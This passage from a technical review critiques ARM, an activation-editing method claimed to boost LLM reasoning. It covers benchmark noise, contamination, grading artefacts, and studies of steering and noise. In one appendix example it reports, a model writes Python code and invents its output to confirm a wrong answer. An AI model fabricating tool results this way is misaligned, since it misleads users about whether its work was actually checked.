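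The HumanEval scores suggest the same problem. Gemma3-27B solves 9.1% of the tasks, while the much smaller Gemma3-4B solves 17.1%. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solves 43.9%. *ZGCM-1* (2026), a report on a new open model, lists 74.9% for Qwen2.5-7B (presumably the Instruct version) on HumanEval+, which uses the same tasks with stricter tests. Anyone repeating the ARM experiment should count unreadable and unfinished answers separately from wrong ones.

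Small details of how a test is run can change scores by more than ARM does. Hochlehnert and colleagues found that AIME 2024 scores varied by up to 8 points between computer clusters and by up to 15 with the sampling temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses words. One model's score dropped from 22.2% to 17.7% when they changed only the evaluation software. They recommend running small benchmarks at least ten times, and tuning the settings for each model but then keeping them the same for all tasks.

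They also retested several methods with reported gains in reasoning. Open-RS is a set of models trained further with reinforcement learning. Its reported gains were 10 to 15 points, but in their tests it showed no significant improvement over the model it started from. Some other methods did better on AIME 2024 than on AIME 2025. A few gains held up, particularly those from training on worked solutions by stronger models.

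Work from 2026 has found similar instability. In *TGRL* (2026), scores on AIME and a similar competition typically had standard deviations of 1 to 4 points across repeated evaluations, even though each evaluation averaged 16 answers per problem. *Phantom Gains* (2026) used three random seeds to repeat a method that trains a model on its own majority answers. Accuracy changed by +4.0, −2.8 and −1.0 points, so a single seed could have shown either a gain or a loss, although training adds randomness that ARM doesn't have. Even with random sampling turned off, so that the model always chose the most likely token, *Projected Distillation* (2026) got slightly different scores from identical evaluations.

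### How easily Qwen2.5-Math improves

Four of the seven models belong to the Qwen2.5 family, whose mathematics models are known for improving under treatments that shouldn't help. According to the review *Checking the Checkers* (2026), reinforcement learning with random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 accuracy by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) repeated the experiment and found the same contrast between Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

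Researchers disagree about why training with random rewards improves scores. One explanation is that it amplifies the model's existing habit of reasoning in the style of computer code, which works well on these problems. Another is contamination, meaning that the model saw the test problems during training. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed the text of 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. The gains from random rewards also largely disappeared on AIME 2025, which is newer than the model. A third group of researchers reports that random rewards can also help some models outside the Qwen family.

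*Reasoning or Memorization?* found that Qwen's official chat template, the standard format for a conversation, substantially lowers the scores of Qwen base models. The score before training therefore probably understates what the model can do, and part of the later gain may also be just the model adapting to that format.

A Qwen2.5-Math model's gain on MATH-500 with ARM is therefore weak evidence of better reasoning. The edit could be helping the model recall problems it has seen or use a format that succeeds more often. AIME 2025 is a cleaner test, and each of the two Qwen2.5-Math models solved one more problem on it with ARM.

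The results for the other families are harder to explain this way. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which did not benefit from random rewards, improved on all five benchmarks with ARM, including by 5.1 points on LiveCodeBench. The Gemma models improved in all 12 tests. If ARM's gains on these models are an artefact, the cause is more likely to be selection or grading problems than anything peculiar to Qwen.

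### Replication and newer models

No other group seems to have published a replication of ARM, and there seem to be no results for models released in 2026. The models that Shi and colleagues tested date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer models of similar size score much higher on the same mathematics benchmarks. *ZGCM-1* gives these figures:

| Model | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
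| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.0 | 11.3 | 6.3 |
| Qwen3-8B, without extended reasoning | 82.3 | 26.2 | 21.7 |
| Olmo 3 7B Instruct | 87.3 | 44.3 | 32.5 |
| ZGCM-1-7B | 89.4 | 33.3 | 43.3 |

Better training has therefore added about 18 points on MATH-500 at this size, compared with ARM's average of 1.5. A gain of 1.5 points without training still has some value, but MATH-500 is becoming a poor test for detecting it. A model that already solves 89% of the problems has only about 50 left to solve, and some of those may have faulty answer keys or unclear wording. A test of ARM on current models would need a larger set of harder problems, preferably published after the models' training data ends.

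## Whether the gains spare factual recall

Shi and colleagues also ran ARM on seven benchmarks that they call non-reasoning tasks, and the scores barely changed. They take this as evidence that the edit affects reasoning specifically. A general improvement, such as tidier answers, would presumably also raise scores on knowledge questions, and general damage would lower them.

### Telling recall from reasoning

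A model can retrieve the answer to a factual recall task in one step, whereas the answer to a multi-step reasoning task depends on at least one intermediate result that the question doesn't state. *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Hong, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) uses the capital of the USA as an example of recall and (5 + 2) × 3 as an example of reasoning, since a model needs the 7 before it can get 21.

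A question can test reasoning in one model and recall in another that saw the answer during training. Changing the numbers in the question helps to tell which it is testing, because a model that only memorised the answer will then get it wrong.

Of the seven tasks, GSM8K is the hardest to defend as non-reasoning. In one problem from its multilingual version, Andy plants 90 geraniums and 40 fewer petunias, and the model must find the total number of flowers. This takes one subtraction (90 − 40 = 50) and one addition (90 + 50 = 140), and no knowledge beyond the meaning of the words. Hong and colleagues classify GSM8K as a reasoning task.

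GPQA Diamond, which Shi and colleagues count as a reasoning benchmark, requires both factual recall and reasoning, as many science questions do. Hong and colleagues show a science question that asks for the strength of a magnetic pulse that turns carbon-13 nuclei by 90° in a microsecond. To answer it, a model has to recall a physical constant and a formula, then do the calculation. A gain on such questions could come from better recall as easily as from better reasoning.

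MMLU tests both factual recall and reasoning, with subjects from history to abstract algebra. A single overall score could hide a gain in mathematics and a loss in history.

The other tests aren't pure recall either. BoolQ mainly tests reading comprehension, since each question comes with a passage containing the answer, and HellaSwag tests common sense. OpenBookQA has questions like whether a suit of armour can conduct electricity, and answering that requires knowing that armour is metal and that metal conducts. The two ARC sets and parts of MMLU come closest to testing recall.

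### Results on the seven tests

Shi and colleagues report these tests for four of their seven models. Each cell gives the score without and with ARM.

| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Gemma3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 78.0 → 78.6 | 83.8 → 83.8 | 80.0 → 82.4 | 86.8 → 86.8 |
| ARC-Easy | 39.3 → 39.3 | 49.7 → 49.7 | 46.6 → 47.1 | 47.1 → 47.1 |
| ARC-Challenge | 35.0 → 35.4 | 47.9 → 47.0 | 49.0 → 48.7 | 44.5 → 45.0 |
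| MMLU | 32.1 → 32.1 | 36.9 → 37.5 | 38.6 → 38.2 | 33.9 → 34.1 |
| BoolQ | 32.6 → 33.4 | 38.6 → 38.7 | 43.3 → 43.2 | 45.0 → 45.2 |
| HellaSwag | 39.1 → 39.5 | 46.9 → 47.1 | 56.8 → 57.3 | 42.0 → 42.0 |
| OpenBookQA | 42.0 → 42.4 | 47.6 → 47.9 | 52.8 → 50.8 | 41.0 → 42.0 |

Of the 28 scores, 26 changed by a point or less. The average change was +0.2 points, or +0.1 without GSM8K, while the same four models gained an average of 2.1 points on MATH-500. (For Qwen2.5-Math-7B on ARC-Challenge, the paper lists a change of 0 beside scores that differ by 0.9, so one of those figures is wrong.)

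Both exceptions come from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which solved about 32 more GSM8K problems with ARM (a gain of 2.4 points) and got ten more OpenBookQA questions wrong (a loss of 2.0). The OpenBookQA loss is within the noise for a test of 500 questions. The GSM8K gain just passes the paired significance threshold of about 2.2 points for a test of GSM8K's size, but one such result among 28 comparisons could easily be luck. Still, it is odd that the clearest gain in the non-reasoning group is on a test of multi-step arithmetic.

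Moving GSM8K to the reasoning group wouldn't help ARM much, though, because two of the four models gained nothing on it.

Shi and colleagues attribute the flat scores to the tasks being factual: the models already have the necessary knowledge and answer formats, so there is little to reorganise. They argue that on reasoning tasks, changing early activations helps a model reorganise what it knows and strengthens its intermediate representations.

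This could explain why ARM doesn't improve recall, but not why ARM doesn't harm it. Moving hundreds or thousands of gate activations away from their trained values could easily disrupt the retrieval of facts, even when a question needs little reorganising.

### Scores below guessing

BoolQ has two possible answers, so random guessing would score about 50%, and always answering "yes" would score about 62%. All four models score well below 50%, with and without ARM. Chance can't explain this. With 3,270 questions, the standard error is less than 0.9 points, so even the highest score (45.2%) is more than five standard errors below 50%.

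A model that guessed in the right format would therefore outscore all four. The most likely explanation is that the grading program couldn't parse many of the answers and marked them wrong. For example, if it parsed 55% of a model's answers and 80% of those were correct, the model would score 44%.

The ARM paper's MMLU baseline is also well below Meta's published scores. Shi and colleagues measured 38.6% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct before applying ARM, while *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Llama Team, Meta, 2024) reports 69.4% with five solved examples in the prompt and 73.0% with written reasoning and no examples. Even the base version of the model gets 66.7% on MMLU in Meta's tests, according to Microsoft Azure's *Meta Llama 3.1 70B* page. The same page gives the base version 79.7% on ARC-Challenge, compared with 49.0% for the Instruct version in the ARM paper.

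This gap doesn't appear on GSM8K, where Meta reports 84.5% for the Instruct model, close to the ARM paper's 80.0%. So the model was probably working normally, and something went wrong in how the multiple-choice and yes-or-no questions were posed or graded. Solved examples show a model what an answer should look like, so leaving them out could account for part of the gap.

Other comparisons in the ARM paper are just as strange. Llama scores lower on ARC-Easy than on ARC-Challenge, which has the harder questions. Gemma3-4B scores slightly higher on the graduate-level questions in GPQA Diamond (34.3%) than on MMLU (33.9%), although both have four answer options.

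These problems matter for the claim about recall because the score combines two things:

score = share of answers the grader can read × accuracy on those answers

If Llama's true MMLU accuracy is 69.4% and the grader can read 55.6% of its answers, the score is 38.6%. If ARM makes the answers tidy enough for the grader to read 58% of them but lowers accuracy to 66.5%, the score is still 38.6%, which hides a loss of nearly three points.

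For the MMLU score to hide a large loss of knowledge from ARM, a rise in the readable share would have to offset the fall in accuracy. If the readable share stayed the same, a five-point loss of accuracy would lower the score by 2.8 points, which would be easy to see in a test of about 14,000 questions with a standard error of 0.4. It would be quite a coincidence for the two changes to cancel out on several tests and in several models. The MMLU results are therefore decent evidence against a large loss of knowledge, at least in Llama. They are weaker evidence for the two Qwen2.5-Math models, whose scores are only 7 to 12 points above guessing and so have less room to fall.

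The scores also undermine part of Shi and colleagues' explanation. If the models already had the right answer formats, they shouldn't score below chance on yes-or-no questions.

### Tuned and untuned runs

Shi and colleagues publish settings for only the six reasoning benchmarks. They may have run the other seven with a single default setting. The results suggest this, since five of the 28 scores on those seven fell, while none of the 39 scores on the reasoning benchmarks did. If so, the contrast between reasoning and recall is partly due to tuning, and choosing settings by their test scores inflates only the tuned results.

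Tuning the edit in the same way for both groups of tests wouldn't be enough for a fair comparison, because the tests differ in size. By the earlier estimate, picking the best of four settings that have no real effect adds about 1.4 points on MATH-500 but only 0.3 on MMLU, which has 28 times as many questions. An edit that does nothing could therefore appear to raise mathematics scores while barely changing knowledge scores.

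Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Gemma3-4B also got exactly the same GSM8K scores with ARM as without it, which is suspicious. If the models sampled their answers at random, two runs of the same model would usually differ by several problems out of 1,319, even without an edit. The models may have always chosen the most likely token, with an edit too weak to change many solutions.

The tests also differ in how much the models write. Researchers often score multiple-choice tests by comparing the probabilities of the options, without letting the model write anything. If Shi and colleagues did this, ARM had one chance to affect each answer, compared with hundreds in a written solution. The split in gains would then be between long and short answers rather than between reasoning and recall. GSM8K, the only one of the seven tests that normally needs a written solution, has the largest average gain (0.75 points),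 which fits this explanation. Running GPQA Diamond with and without written reasoning would be a good test, because it would keep the required knowledge constant and change only the length of the answer.

Even at face value, the split isn't statistically secure. To show that an edit helps reasoning more than recall, the difference between the two gains has to be larger than its own error:

SE of the difference = √( SE(reasoning gain)² + SE(recall gain)² )

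Llama's score rises 2.8 points on MATH-500 and falls 0.4 points on MMLU. The difference between these changes is 3.2 points, with a standard error of about 2.25, so it isn't significant. Averaged over the four models, the difference is 2.0 points with a standard error of about 1.1, which is just short of significance even before adjusting for tuning. Nearly all of this standard error comes from MATH-500.

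### A direction that separates reasoning from recall

An edit could in principle affect reasoning and recall differently, whether or not ARM does. Hong and colleagues looked for a linear reasoning feature (LiReF), a direction in the residual stream that separates the two.

They used GPT-4o to score questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, from 0 (pure recall) to 1 (multi-step reasoning), and split them into recall and reasoning groups at 0.5. They added GSM8K and its multilingual version, MGSM, to the reasoning group. To the recall group they added PopQA, which asks open-ended questions about people, places and things, and the humanities part of C-Eval, a Chinese exam benchmark. For each question, they recorded the residual stream vector in each layer at the last token before the model starts its answer. A layer's LiReF is the average of these vectors over the reasoning questions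 minus their average over the recall questions.

If those averages were (2, 1) and (−1, 1), the direction would be (3, 0). The researchers then added α times this direction to the vector of every token in one layer. With α = 0.1, that would add (0.3, 0) and push the model towards reasoning, while a negative α would push it towards recall.

The direction separated the two groups in all four model families tested, most clearly in the middle layers. In the Llama 3 8B base model, a question's position along this direction had a rank correlation of 0.84 with GPT-4o's score. Programming tasks, including HumanEval, lay near the boundary, which suggests they draw on both abilities.

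Hong and colleagues then edited the four base models, using a positive α for reasoning tests and a negative α for recall tests. They chose the size of α using separate validation questions.

| Base model | MMLU-Pro, recall part | PopQA | C-Eval humanities | MMLU-Pro, reasoning part | GSM8K | MGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 41.1 → 48.3 | 33.4 → 35.6 | 45.2 → 47.4 | 24.2 → 33.5 | 49.0 → 53.1 | 28.5 → 34.6 |
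| Gemma 2 9B | 37.5 → 50.1 | 29.2 → 30.3 | 52.1 → 52.1 | 29.2 → 44.7 | 61.9 → 63.5 | 45.8 → 47.0 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 37.8 → 43.6 | 30.1 → 30.9 | 38.2 → 44.0 | 20.8 → 21.7 | 35.1 → 36.2 | 12.0 → 12.0 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 19.4 → 25.0 | 19.2 → 20.1 | 26.0 → 28.9 | 11.3 → 16.5 | 11.5 → 12.3 | 10.1 → 11.3 |

Of the 24 scores, 22 rose and none fell. Scores rose by an average of almost 8 points on each half of MMLU-Pro, but by only 1.3 points on PopQA and 1.9 on GSM8K. Part of the MMLU-Pro gain may therefore come from how the base models handle long lists of options, rather than from recall or reasoning.

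Hong and colleagues varied the strength of the edit, α, and tested the models on GSM8K, the recall part of MMLU-Pro, and GSM-Symbolic, which takes 100 GSM8K problems and makes 50 versions of each with different numbers. As α rose above zero, accuracy on both arithmetic tests improved in all four models. Accuracy on the recall questions improved as α fell. Negative values of α, which push a model towards recall, lowered accuracy more on GSM-Symbolic than on GSM8K, where a small push raised it slightly. Hong and colleagues suspect that the two tests differed because the models had seen some GSM8K problems in training and partly remembered the answers.

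One of their examples shows how reasoning can interfere with recall. Asked how fast a sound wave travels when its frequency is four times higher, the Llama 3 8B base model worked out that the wavelength is a quarter as long and wrongly concluded that the speed also falls to a quarter. When pushed towards recall, it correctly answered that the speed doesn't depend on the frequency.

The main weakness of the study is its definition of reasoning. The instructions to GPT-4o add 0.5 to a question's score if it contains a number and 0.3 for each calculation step. They also give a legal question a score of 0.35, which puts it in the recall group even though they describe it as needing multi-step reasoning. The direction could therefore partly represent arithmetic, or just the presence of numbers. Three of the researchers scored 100 questions by the same instructions and largely agreed with GPT-4o,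 but that only shows GPT-4o applied the instructions as intended. The presence of numbers is a harder explanation to defend for the GSM-Symbolic result, because those problems contain as many numbers as the ones in GSM8K and the edit still affected them differently.

The study makes ARM's claim more plausible by showing that an edit without retraining can shift the balance between reasoning and recall. But in the study, helping one hurt the other, whereas ARM reportedly improves reasoning without harming recall. If ARM works by pushing models along the LiReF, recall should get worse. Measuring how far ARM moves the middle-layer vectors in that direction would help test whether it works this way.

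### Facts in the early layers

Intact recall is also surprising because ARM edits the first feed-forward layer, and early feed-forward layers seem to help retrieve facts. In 2022, Meng and colleagues introduced ROME, which changes a single fact in a model by editing the weights of one feed-forward layer. Its success supported the view that feed-forward layers store facts, although its edits were in the middle of the model rather than at the start.

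In *Addressing the Reasoning Gap*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) examined how GPT-2 Large, an older 36-layer model, answers questions that combine two facts. For instance, to name the head of state of Fernando Santos's country, a model must link Santos to Portugal and Portugal to its president. The researchers replaced Santos with Lionel Messi and estimated how much each connection in the network contributed to the change in the answer.

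Across 100 such questions, feed-forward activity dominated the first eleven layers, which Zhao and colleagues interpret as the model first retrieving the fact. Feed-forward activity clustered again around layers 17 to 22 (counting from zero), possibly where the model combines facts, and both attention and feed-forward components were active near the end. For one question, they compared the full chain with its second step alone and found that the components used only in the full chain were mostly in the middle and later layers.

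A model can recall a new fact without being able to reason with it. After ROME edits to GPT-2 XL, the model gave the new fact 61.5% of the time when asked directly, but answered only 12.5% of the questions that required combining it with other facts. Some of this drop is unavoidable, since these questions also depend on the model knowing the other facts. But a method that trains the model on such questions reached 40.5%, so missing facts can't fully explain the drop.

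Retrieving facts and combining them are partly separate, but retrieval comes first. An edit that damages retrieval should also hurt the reasoning that depends on it, including on GPQA Diamond, where every model's score rose with ARM. The claimed pattern therefore requires a partly random edit in the first layer to leave retrieval intact and somehow improve what happens later.

The edit could still leave factual recall intact. The findings on GPT-2 Large cover eleven layers together, so the first layer may contribute little to retrieval. GPT-2 also has no gate in its feed-forward layers, and the models that ARM edits may organise facts differently. The edit may also be small enough for later layers to correct.

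ARM may also do damage that the tests missed. Zhao and colleagues measured how much five fact-editing methods changed MMLU scores, and the largest change was 0.34 points. These methods target particular facts, so the change should be small, but the result shows that a model's facts can be altered while its MMLU score stays nearly the same. Damage in the first layer would probably show up first in rare names, which the tokenizer splits into several pieces and the early layers have to put back together. Multiple-choice questions often include the relevant name among the options, so the model only has to recognise it.

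None of the seven tests requires a model to recall a fact without answer options or a passage. PopQA and TriviaQA were both available and suitable for this. According to Microsoft Azure's *Meta Llama 3 8B* page, the older Llama 3 8B base model scores 78.5% on TriviaQA, which is high enough for a loss to show.

### A fair test

A fair test would use the same facts for recall and reasoning questions. Researchers could ask a model for Santos's nationality, then for Portugal's head of state, and then for the head of state of Santos's country. If ARM improves reasoning and spares recall, accuracy on the single facts should stay the same, and accuracy should rise on combined questions whose parts the model already answers correctly. If accuracy rises on both, the edit has a more general effect, such as improving the format of the answers. If accuracy on the single facts falls, the edit harms recall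 in a way that the published tests didn't detect.

The evaluation should include two versions of each question, one that allows a written solution and one that requires an immediate answer, to separate the effect of reasoning from that of writing more. A second pair of tests could use GSM-Symbolic for arithmetic and PopQA for recall, since both require the model to produce its own answer.

As on the reasoning benchmarks, the researchers should choose the settings on held-out questions and count unreadable answers separately from wrong ones. Before switching ARM on, they should check that the unedited model roughly matches the scores its developer reported.

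They would also need many more questions, because a test with too few can miss a real loss. If the largest acceptable loss in recall is one percentage point, the margin of error has to be smaller than that. For a model that answers half the questions correctly, a margin of one point requires about 9,600 questions under the usual rule for paired comparisons. Running that many takes little compute when each answer is only a few words long. The reasoning tests need a similar number. The 5,000 problems in GSM-Symbolic would give a margin of about 1.4 points, compared with 4.4 for MATH-500 at the same accuracy. But the GSM-Symbolic problems come from only 100 templates, so the real margin would be wider.

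## Why the edit might help reasoning

Shi and colleagues offer two explanations for ARM's gains, if those gains are real. ARM may strengthen digits, operators and other tokens that the model represents too weakly (under-activation), or it may lead the model to try a wider range of solutions (exploration). They don't test a third possibility, that ARM changes how the model writes its answers without improving its reasoning (elicitation). More than one explanation could be true, but they make different predictions.

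### Under-activated symbols

Shi and colleagues sorted the tokens of MATH-500 into digits, operators, conjunctions and everything else, then measured the average share of near-zero activations in each class. The share was substantially higher for digits, operators and conjunctions than for other tokens. Mathematics depends on numbers, operators and words like "if", so Shi and colleagues conclude that the model's activations for these tokens are too weak and that ARM helps by strengthening them.

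However, more near-zero activations don't necessarily mean a weaker representation. The vectors (1, 0, 0, 0) and (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) have the same length, although three entries of the first are zero. A digit may need fewer channels than a word with several meanings.

Besides being more important for reasoning, digits, operators and conjunctions are short and very common, while the remaining class includes rare words and word pieces that the early layers have to assemble. Measuring "the" and the comma separately would help separate the effect of frequency from that of importance, since both are common but neither is especially important in mathematics. If they also have many near-zero activations, the pattern probably reflects how common a token is.

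ARM edits every token, so it doesn't target these symbols either. Suppose symbols make up 30% of the tokens, and 30% of their activations are near zero, compared with 20% for other tokens. Symbols would then account for only 39% of near-zero activations, and most of ARM's edits would be to ordinary words.

The random amounts are another problem for the idea that ARM amplifies weak signals. Amplifying would multiply the activations, so one of 0.02 would stay twice as large as one of 0.01. ARM instead adds a random amount from the same range to each, which keeps their signs but hides most of the difference in size.

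ARM's results don't fit this explanation well. If ARM worked by strengthening numbers and operators, it should help on GSM8K, but two of the four models gained nothing there. General-purpose base models also gained very little on MATH-500. Shi and colleagues suggest that ARM may not strongly affect how base models process digits and operators. Comparing the share of near-zero activations in a base model and its Instruct version would test this.

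### What small activations contribute

Activation-sparsity methods speed up a model by treating its smallest activations as zero and skipping the calculations that depend on them. The resulting loss of accuracy gives some idea of how much information small activations carry. *RoShift* (Song, Seo and colleagues, 2026) compared several such methods on five models and 11 benchmarks. Skipping half of the multiplications in the transformer layers lowered average accuracy by 3.2 points with TEAL, an earlier method, and by 1.6 points with RoShift.

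Many small activations therefore seem to contribute little, which counts somewhat against the idea that they hold important information that needs amplifying. But the loss was larger in mathematics. The table shows the three models that score above 20% on MATH-500.

| Model | MMLU: full model | TEAL | RoShift | MATH-500: full model | TEAL | RoShift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 65.6 | 60.0 | 62.3 | 21.6 | 15.2 | 17.8 |
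| Qwen2.5-7B | 74.2 | 71.3 | 73.1 | 49.6 | 42.0 | 44.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 76.9 | 74.2 | 75.1 | 57.4 | 51.0 | 52.0 |

With TEAL, Qwen2.5-7B lost 7.6 points on MATH-500 but only 2.9 on MMLU. Mathematics may depend more on weak signals, but a simpler explanation is that small errors can build up over the hundreds of tokens in a written solution, whereas the MMLU test only compared the probabilities of the answer options.

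RoShift does better than TEAL partly because it judges how small an activation is by its distance from the channel's median instead of from zero. Song and colleagues found that the gate activations of SiLU models cluster around a typical value for each channel, and that this value usually isn't zero. RoShift subtracts the median before deciding which activations to drop and corrects for the subtraction at the end of the layer, so a dropped activation returns to the median instead of becoming zero. In Llama-3.1-8B, adding this step to a basic method raised average accuracy from 52.4% to 58.6%, compared with 63.9% for the full model.

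This matters for ARM because a value near zero can be unusual and informative. Suppose a channel's gate activation is normally −0.14 but is −0.01 for a particular token. ARM would count −0.01 as near zero, and the average downward push from the ten-channel example (0.13) would move the activation back to its usual −0.14, erasing the signal that the edit was supposed to strengthen.

The sparsity results cover all layers and the inputs to attention, so they are only indirect evidence about the first layer's gate. They also concern a much smaller change than ARM's. Setting an activation of 0.01 to zero changes it by 0.01, while ARM changed it by 0.525 on average in the same example. At most, these results help explain why overwriting the original values does little harm, but not why larger random values would help.

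### Wider exploration

Shi and colleagues also suggest that ARM lets a model explore more ways of solving a problem. They tested three models on MATH-500 and AIME 2024, and ARM raised pass@3 on both. It also raised 2-gram diversity, which measures the variety of neighbouring word pairs in the answers.

Pass@3 can rise without any extra exploration. A model that solves a problem 30% of the time solves it at least once in three attempts 65.7% of the time. If its success rate rises to 32%, that figure rises by 2.9 points to 68.6%, even if its attempts are no more varied than before. A rise in pass@3 is evidence of extra exploration only if it is larger than the improvement in pass@1 implies. Shi and colleagues don't make this comparison.

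The diversity measure is also ambiguous, because two solutions can use different words for the same steps. An answer that repeats one sentence until it reaches the length limit has very few distinct word pairs, so an edit that stopped such loops would raise measured diversity even if the model's solutions used no new approaches.

Even real diversity doesn't always help. *Test-time Diverse Reasoning by Riemannian Activation Steering* (2025) describes a method that pushes the internal activations of several solutions apart, but notes that diverse activations don't necessarily produce diverse reasoning. *GTS* (2026) compared two ways of adding randomness to models that reason in internal vectors instead of words. Plain Gaussian noise often produced more distinct answers than a trained sampler, but it didn't give better results over many attempts. In *LaDiR* (2025), which tested another model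 of this kind on number puzzles, doubling the initial noise improved diversity and best-of-100 accuracy. Tripling it raised diversity further but made the results worse.

### Noise and temperature

Any random disturbance or a higher sampling temperature could have similar effects on diversity. A model scores each possible next token, then divides the scores by the temperature before turning them into probabilities. If there are only two possible tokens and one scores 1 higher than the other, the model picks the higher-scoring token 73% of the time at temperature 1 and 62% of the time at temperature 2.

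Noise changes the scores themselves. Suppose it makes the gap between the two options' scores 3 in half of the runs and −1 in the other half. The option that originally scored higher then has a probability of 95% or 27%, which averages to 61%. Over many runs, this looks almost the same as doubling the temperature. Within a single run, however, noise can put the other option first, which changing the temperature cannot do.

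No published study seems to have measured how adding plain random noise to an ordinary language model's feed-forward activations during a run affects its reasoning accuracy. The closest is *From Noise to Diversity* (2026), which added noise to the input instead. The researchers inserted 10 to 20 random vectors before or after the question, drawing each number from a normal distribution with the same mean and spread as the model's embedding table. They trained nothing and drew new vectors for each answer.

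The random vectors widened the search. With ordinary sampling at temperature 1, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct solved 20.0% of the AIME 2024 problems at least once in 16 attempts. Adding the same random vectors in all 16 attempts raised this to 30.0%, and drawing new ones for each attempt raised it to 36.7%. Ordinary sampling at other temperatures did not close the gap.

Raising the temperature was also far more harmful to accuracy than using the random vectors. The random vectors changed the first token's probabilities more than a temperature of 2 did, but less than a temperature of 3. Accuracy on MATH-500 was 20.8% at temperature 2 and 1.4% at temperature 3, but 73.3% with random vectors at temperature 1.

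In the same study, results differed between tasks much as reported for ARM. The next table gives accuracy without and with random vectors added after the question. MBPP+ consists of short Python problems, and PIQA tests common sense about everyday objects.

| Model | HumanEval+ | MBPP+ | MMLU | PIQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 45.7 → 51.6 | 48.1 → 52.4 | 61.3 → 61.2 | 77.2 → 76.3 |
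| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 71.3 → 74.2 | 65.6 → 69.9 | 73.1 → 73.3 | 87.4 → 87.6 |

Coding scores rose by 3 to 6 points, while multiple-choice scores barely changed. The MMLU baselines are normal here, so faulty grading probably doesn't explain the flat scores. This pattern can therefore occur without editing the near-zero activations.

The random vectors helped even though they are all different, whereas Shi and colleagues attribute the benefit of slashes to their uniformity and argue that varied content does harm. They could reply that random vectors, like slashes, take attention from other tokens and so may also reduce the number of near-zero activations, but this would not reconcile the result with their claim about varied content.

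Exploration is a weaker explanation for ARM's main result, a gain in pass@1. Varied attempts help when a model can make several and the best is kept. With only one attempt, a random change helps only if it turns wrong answers into right ones more often than the reverse, and nothing about random search makes that likely. In *From Noise to Diversity*, single-attempt accuracy on MATH-500 stayed about the same while the success rate over many attempts rose.

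The timing of the noise may matter too. Like the slashes, the random vectors receive less attention as the solution grows, so they influence the model most when it chooses an approach and less as it works out the details. If ARM draws new random amounts for every token, it disturbs the last line of a calculation as much as the first.

### A change in how the model answers

According to the elicitation account, the model could already solve the problems it gets right only after the edit, but it failed them for other reasons, such as writing code it couldn't run, using an unsuitable format or not finishing. If so, the gains should shrink when the test no longer penalises these failures.

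The ARM paper shows no answers from before and after ARM, but its appendix has four pairs of answers without and with slashes, including the three examples described earlier. These four pairs give mixed support to this account.

- **The sixth power of √7 + √5.** Both answers use the same idea, which is to add the sixth power of √7 − √5 to get a whole number. Running a program like the one that the model wrote without slashes would give the correct answer. The slashes seem to have changed how the model did the calculation, but not its reasoning.
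- **The dog walkers.** The problem says that two possible changes would produce the same pay ratio. Without slashes, the model wrongly requires both ratios to equal the current one, 4 to 3. Running its program would only give x = 0, which the problem rules out. With slashes, it sets up the right equation. Here the reasoning did improve.
- **The sine curve.** The problem includes the code that draws the graph, which contains the formula 2 sin(3x + π) + 1. The model could have copied the answer, π, from there, which would explain how it was right despite its false statement about the curve.
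- **The geometric sequence.** The appendix introduces its examples as wrong answers that become right, but both answers to this problem are wrong. The eighth term of 125/9, 25/3, 5, 3, … is 243/625. The model answers 81/2125 without slashes and 81/215 with them, after failing to simplify the same fraction. Both times it then writes a Python program and invents an output that confirms its mistake.

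Running the code would have fixed the first problem without slashes and the last one in both versions. ARM may change answers in other ways, but an accuracy score alone can't separate better reasoning from a better way of carrying it out.

### Recovering from the wrong format

*From Noise to Diversity* provides stronger evidence that a meaningless disturbance can restore lost accuracy. The researchers tested two Qwen2.5-Math base models in a chat format those models weren't trained for, and compared them with Instruct models trained for that format. The table shows accuracy on GSM8K.

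| Model | No random vectors | Before the question | After the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct | 85.3 | 85.3 | 85.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | 95.5 | 94.9 | 95.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, unsuitable format | 37.5 | 66.1 | 50.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, unsuitable format | 58.3 | 56.3 | 75.9 |

Random vectors raised the 1.5B base model's score by up to 28.6 points but barely helped the Instruct versions. Vectors with no content can't give a model arithmetic skill, so they must have brought out an ability that the format was suppressing. But the 7B base model's AIME 2024 score fell from 23.3% to 20.0% when the vectors came after the question and to 9.3% when they came before it.

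Shi and colleagues tested ARM on the same two base models. In the ARM paper, the unedited models score 78.0% and 83.8% on GSM8K, much higher than here, so a poor format was probably lowering their scores less. That leaves less room for a recovery of this size, but ARM's gains are also much smaller.

The content of the added vectors hardly seems to matter. In a test of three published methods that train such vectors to improve reasoning, random vectors replaced the trained ones. With Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct, MATH-500 accuracy went from 72.3% to 75.1% for one method, from 74.1% to 73.8% for another and from 72.9% to 73.7% for the third. Each method came with an explanation of what its vectors had learned, but random vectors worked about as well. ARM has not had a comparable test.

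### Finishing the answer

A small edit can also help a model finish its answers. Fan, He and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, gave Qwen3.5 27B access to its own weights and graded answers and asked it to improve itself without training. 80.5% of its answers hit the 4,096-token limit before they were complete, but 96% of those it completed were correct. In another test with a larger limit, the model repeated one sentence 549 times and never answered.

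The edit uses the difference between the model's average internal vector for 20 answers that finished and its average for 20 that didn't, both taken at layer 8 of 64. It removes 5% of that direction from what the layer writes to the residual stream. Accuracy on practice problems rose from 22.4% to 29.6% with a 4,096-token limit. On new problems with a 16,384-token limit, it rose only from 57.2% to 58.3%.

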